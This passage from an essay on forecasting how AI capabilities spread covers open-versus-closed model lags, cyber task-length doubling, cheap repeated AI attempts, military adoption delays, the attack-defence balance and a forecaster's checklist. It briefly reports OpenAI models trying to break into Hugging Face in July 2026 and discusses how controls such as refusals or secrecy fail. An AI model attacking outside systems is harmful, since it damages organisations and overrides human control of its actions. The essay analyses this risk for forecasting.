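A lead that compounds should show up as a widening gap. Measured in months, the gap has changed little. Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose from about three months to four, while AISI's estimate for hacking fell. But months can hide a growing difference when progress speeds up. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If open models are a fixed number of months behind, the ratio between the longest tasks the two kinds of model can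 handle is

ratio = 2^(lag / doubling time)

With a five-month lag and task length doubling every 4.7 months, the closed model can handle tasks about twice as long as the open model can. If the doubling time fell to 2.5 months, the same lag would mean tasks four times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the 4.7-month trend, but AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend.

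Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, make a separate argument that computing power will matter more than expertise. They consider a problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a way to break a code. They estimate that a team of human experts might spend a million dollars and a year on one promising idea, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. An AI attempt is then worth making even if its chance of success is a tiny fraction of the human team's.

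This makes research cheap for everyone but favours whoever can try most often. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success. A group that can afford 10,000 attempts has a 1 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and a government that can afford 10 million is almost certain to. Generous and colleagues work at or with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and have an interest in more computing for such laboratories, but the arithmetic holds wherever checking an attempt costs little. It does not hold for jet engines, because engineers have to build and run an engine to test its design.

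AI has already compressed decades of research in one field. Generous and colleagues calculate that, at the 1994–2016 rate of progress, scientists would have needed until the 2070s to predict protein structures as accurately as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did in 2020. But DeepMind published the program's code the following summer, so its lead in the method lasted less than a year. A company or government that wanted a military advantage would keep such a result secret, and outsiders would not know about its lead.

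A compounding lead remains possible and untested. The lag figures are evidence that it has not yet begun, but they are weaker evidence about what will happen once AI does most of the research.

### Armies and defenders

Slow adoption can waste a lead in research. Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, found in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that American forces use AI mostly in narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. These applications made the air campaign against Iran much faster and larger but did not bring strategic success. Steckler blames entrenched habits, slow procurement and a weakened industrial base. Mass-producing autonomous drones would also require alternatives to Chinese parts, and these do not exist yet.

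The period in which an army has an ability to itself is roughly

exclusive period = rivals' lag + rivals' adoption time − own adoption time

Suppose an army gets a new model seven months before its rivals get an equivalent, but needs 18 months to put it to use. If the rivals are equally slow, the army will be the only one using such a model for seven months. But a rival that can adopt in three months, perhaps a small group, will be using its model eight months before the army does. Steckler expects a war with a great power to remove most of the barriers to adoption, though perhaps too late, so peacetime adoption times may be a poor guide to wartime ones.

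AI also helps defenders more directly than most earlier technologies did. A model that finds a flaw in a program can tell the program's owner how to repair it, whereas a quadcopter that finds a gap in a base's defences is of limited use in closing it. In July 2026, when OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face, a website that distributes open models, the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. The safety researcher Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot.

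The evidence supports both of them. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that hacking favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and found that AI would strengthen some on each side. Defenders design their own networks and can watch them, but they must keep their systems working throughout, while attackers choose when to strike and need only one success. The Firefox experiment illustrates Papadatos's point, since the attacks worked after a fix was published but before it reached users' computers. AI will probably help software companies with good engineers and hurt organisations that install updates months late.

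### What a forecaster should do differently

The earlier forecasts went wrong in ways that a forecaster of AI can partly avoid.

1. **Forecast each version for each user.** Treat the best hosted model, the best open-weight model and the best model for a home computer as separate technologies. For each, write down what a great power, a poor state, a criminal gang with $10,000 and a single person with a laptop could do with it. This would have made RAND's drone researchers estimate what an insurgent could do with a one-way quadcopter.

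2. **Estimate when each user can afford it.** If a task costs C today, a user has a budget of B and the price falls r times a year, the wait in years is

   t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

A task that costs $1 million today would cost $1,000 after about 2.7 years if the price fell 13-fold each year, and after about 4.3 years if it fell fivefold. A forecast should give both figures and add the costs that AI does not reduce.

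3. **List what else the user needs.** Scarce materials and hands-on skill kept nuclear and biological weapons from small groups. Ask whether a model can replace the missing skill or whether somebody might sell a finished product that makes it unnecessary. If neither is likely, forecast that the technology will not spread, and say so plainly.

4. **Measure the leader's advantage in more than months.** Track how much longer or harder the tasks are that the best model can complete, and ask companies and governments what they have not released. Then compare the rivals' lag with each side's adoption time.

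5. **Give the compounding lead its own probability.** Do not average it into a forecast of gradual spread, because the middle of the two describes neither. Say in advance what evidence would raise the figure, such as a gap in task length that widens in three successive tests while AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research.

6. **Name the control and its failure.** A forecast that a company will keep a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands should say whether it relies on refusals, on closing accounts or on secrecy, and what happens when another company publishes an equivalent. Anthropic's restriction in April 2026 should have prompted a forecast of when an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview.

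7. **Write forecasts that can fail.** The 2008 prediction of a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was too vague to score. A better one would give a probability that, by 1 July 2027, an open-weight model will take over AISI's hardened network in at least half of its attempts, with no human help.

8. **Ask people outside the sponsor's field.** Police officers, hobbyists and people who sell consumer electronics see different users from those whom defence officials see. Pay one of them to write the case against the draft, and publish it alongside the forecast.
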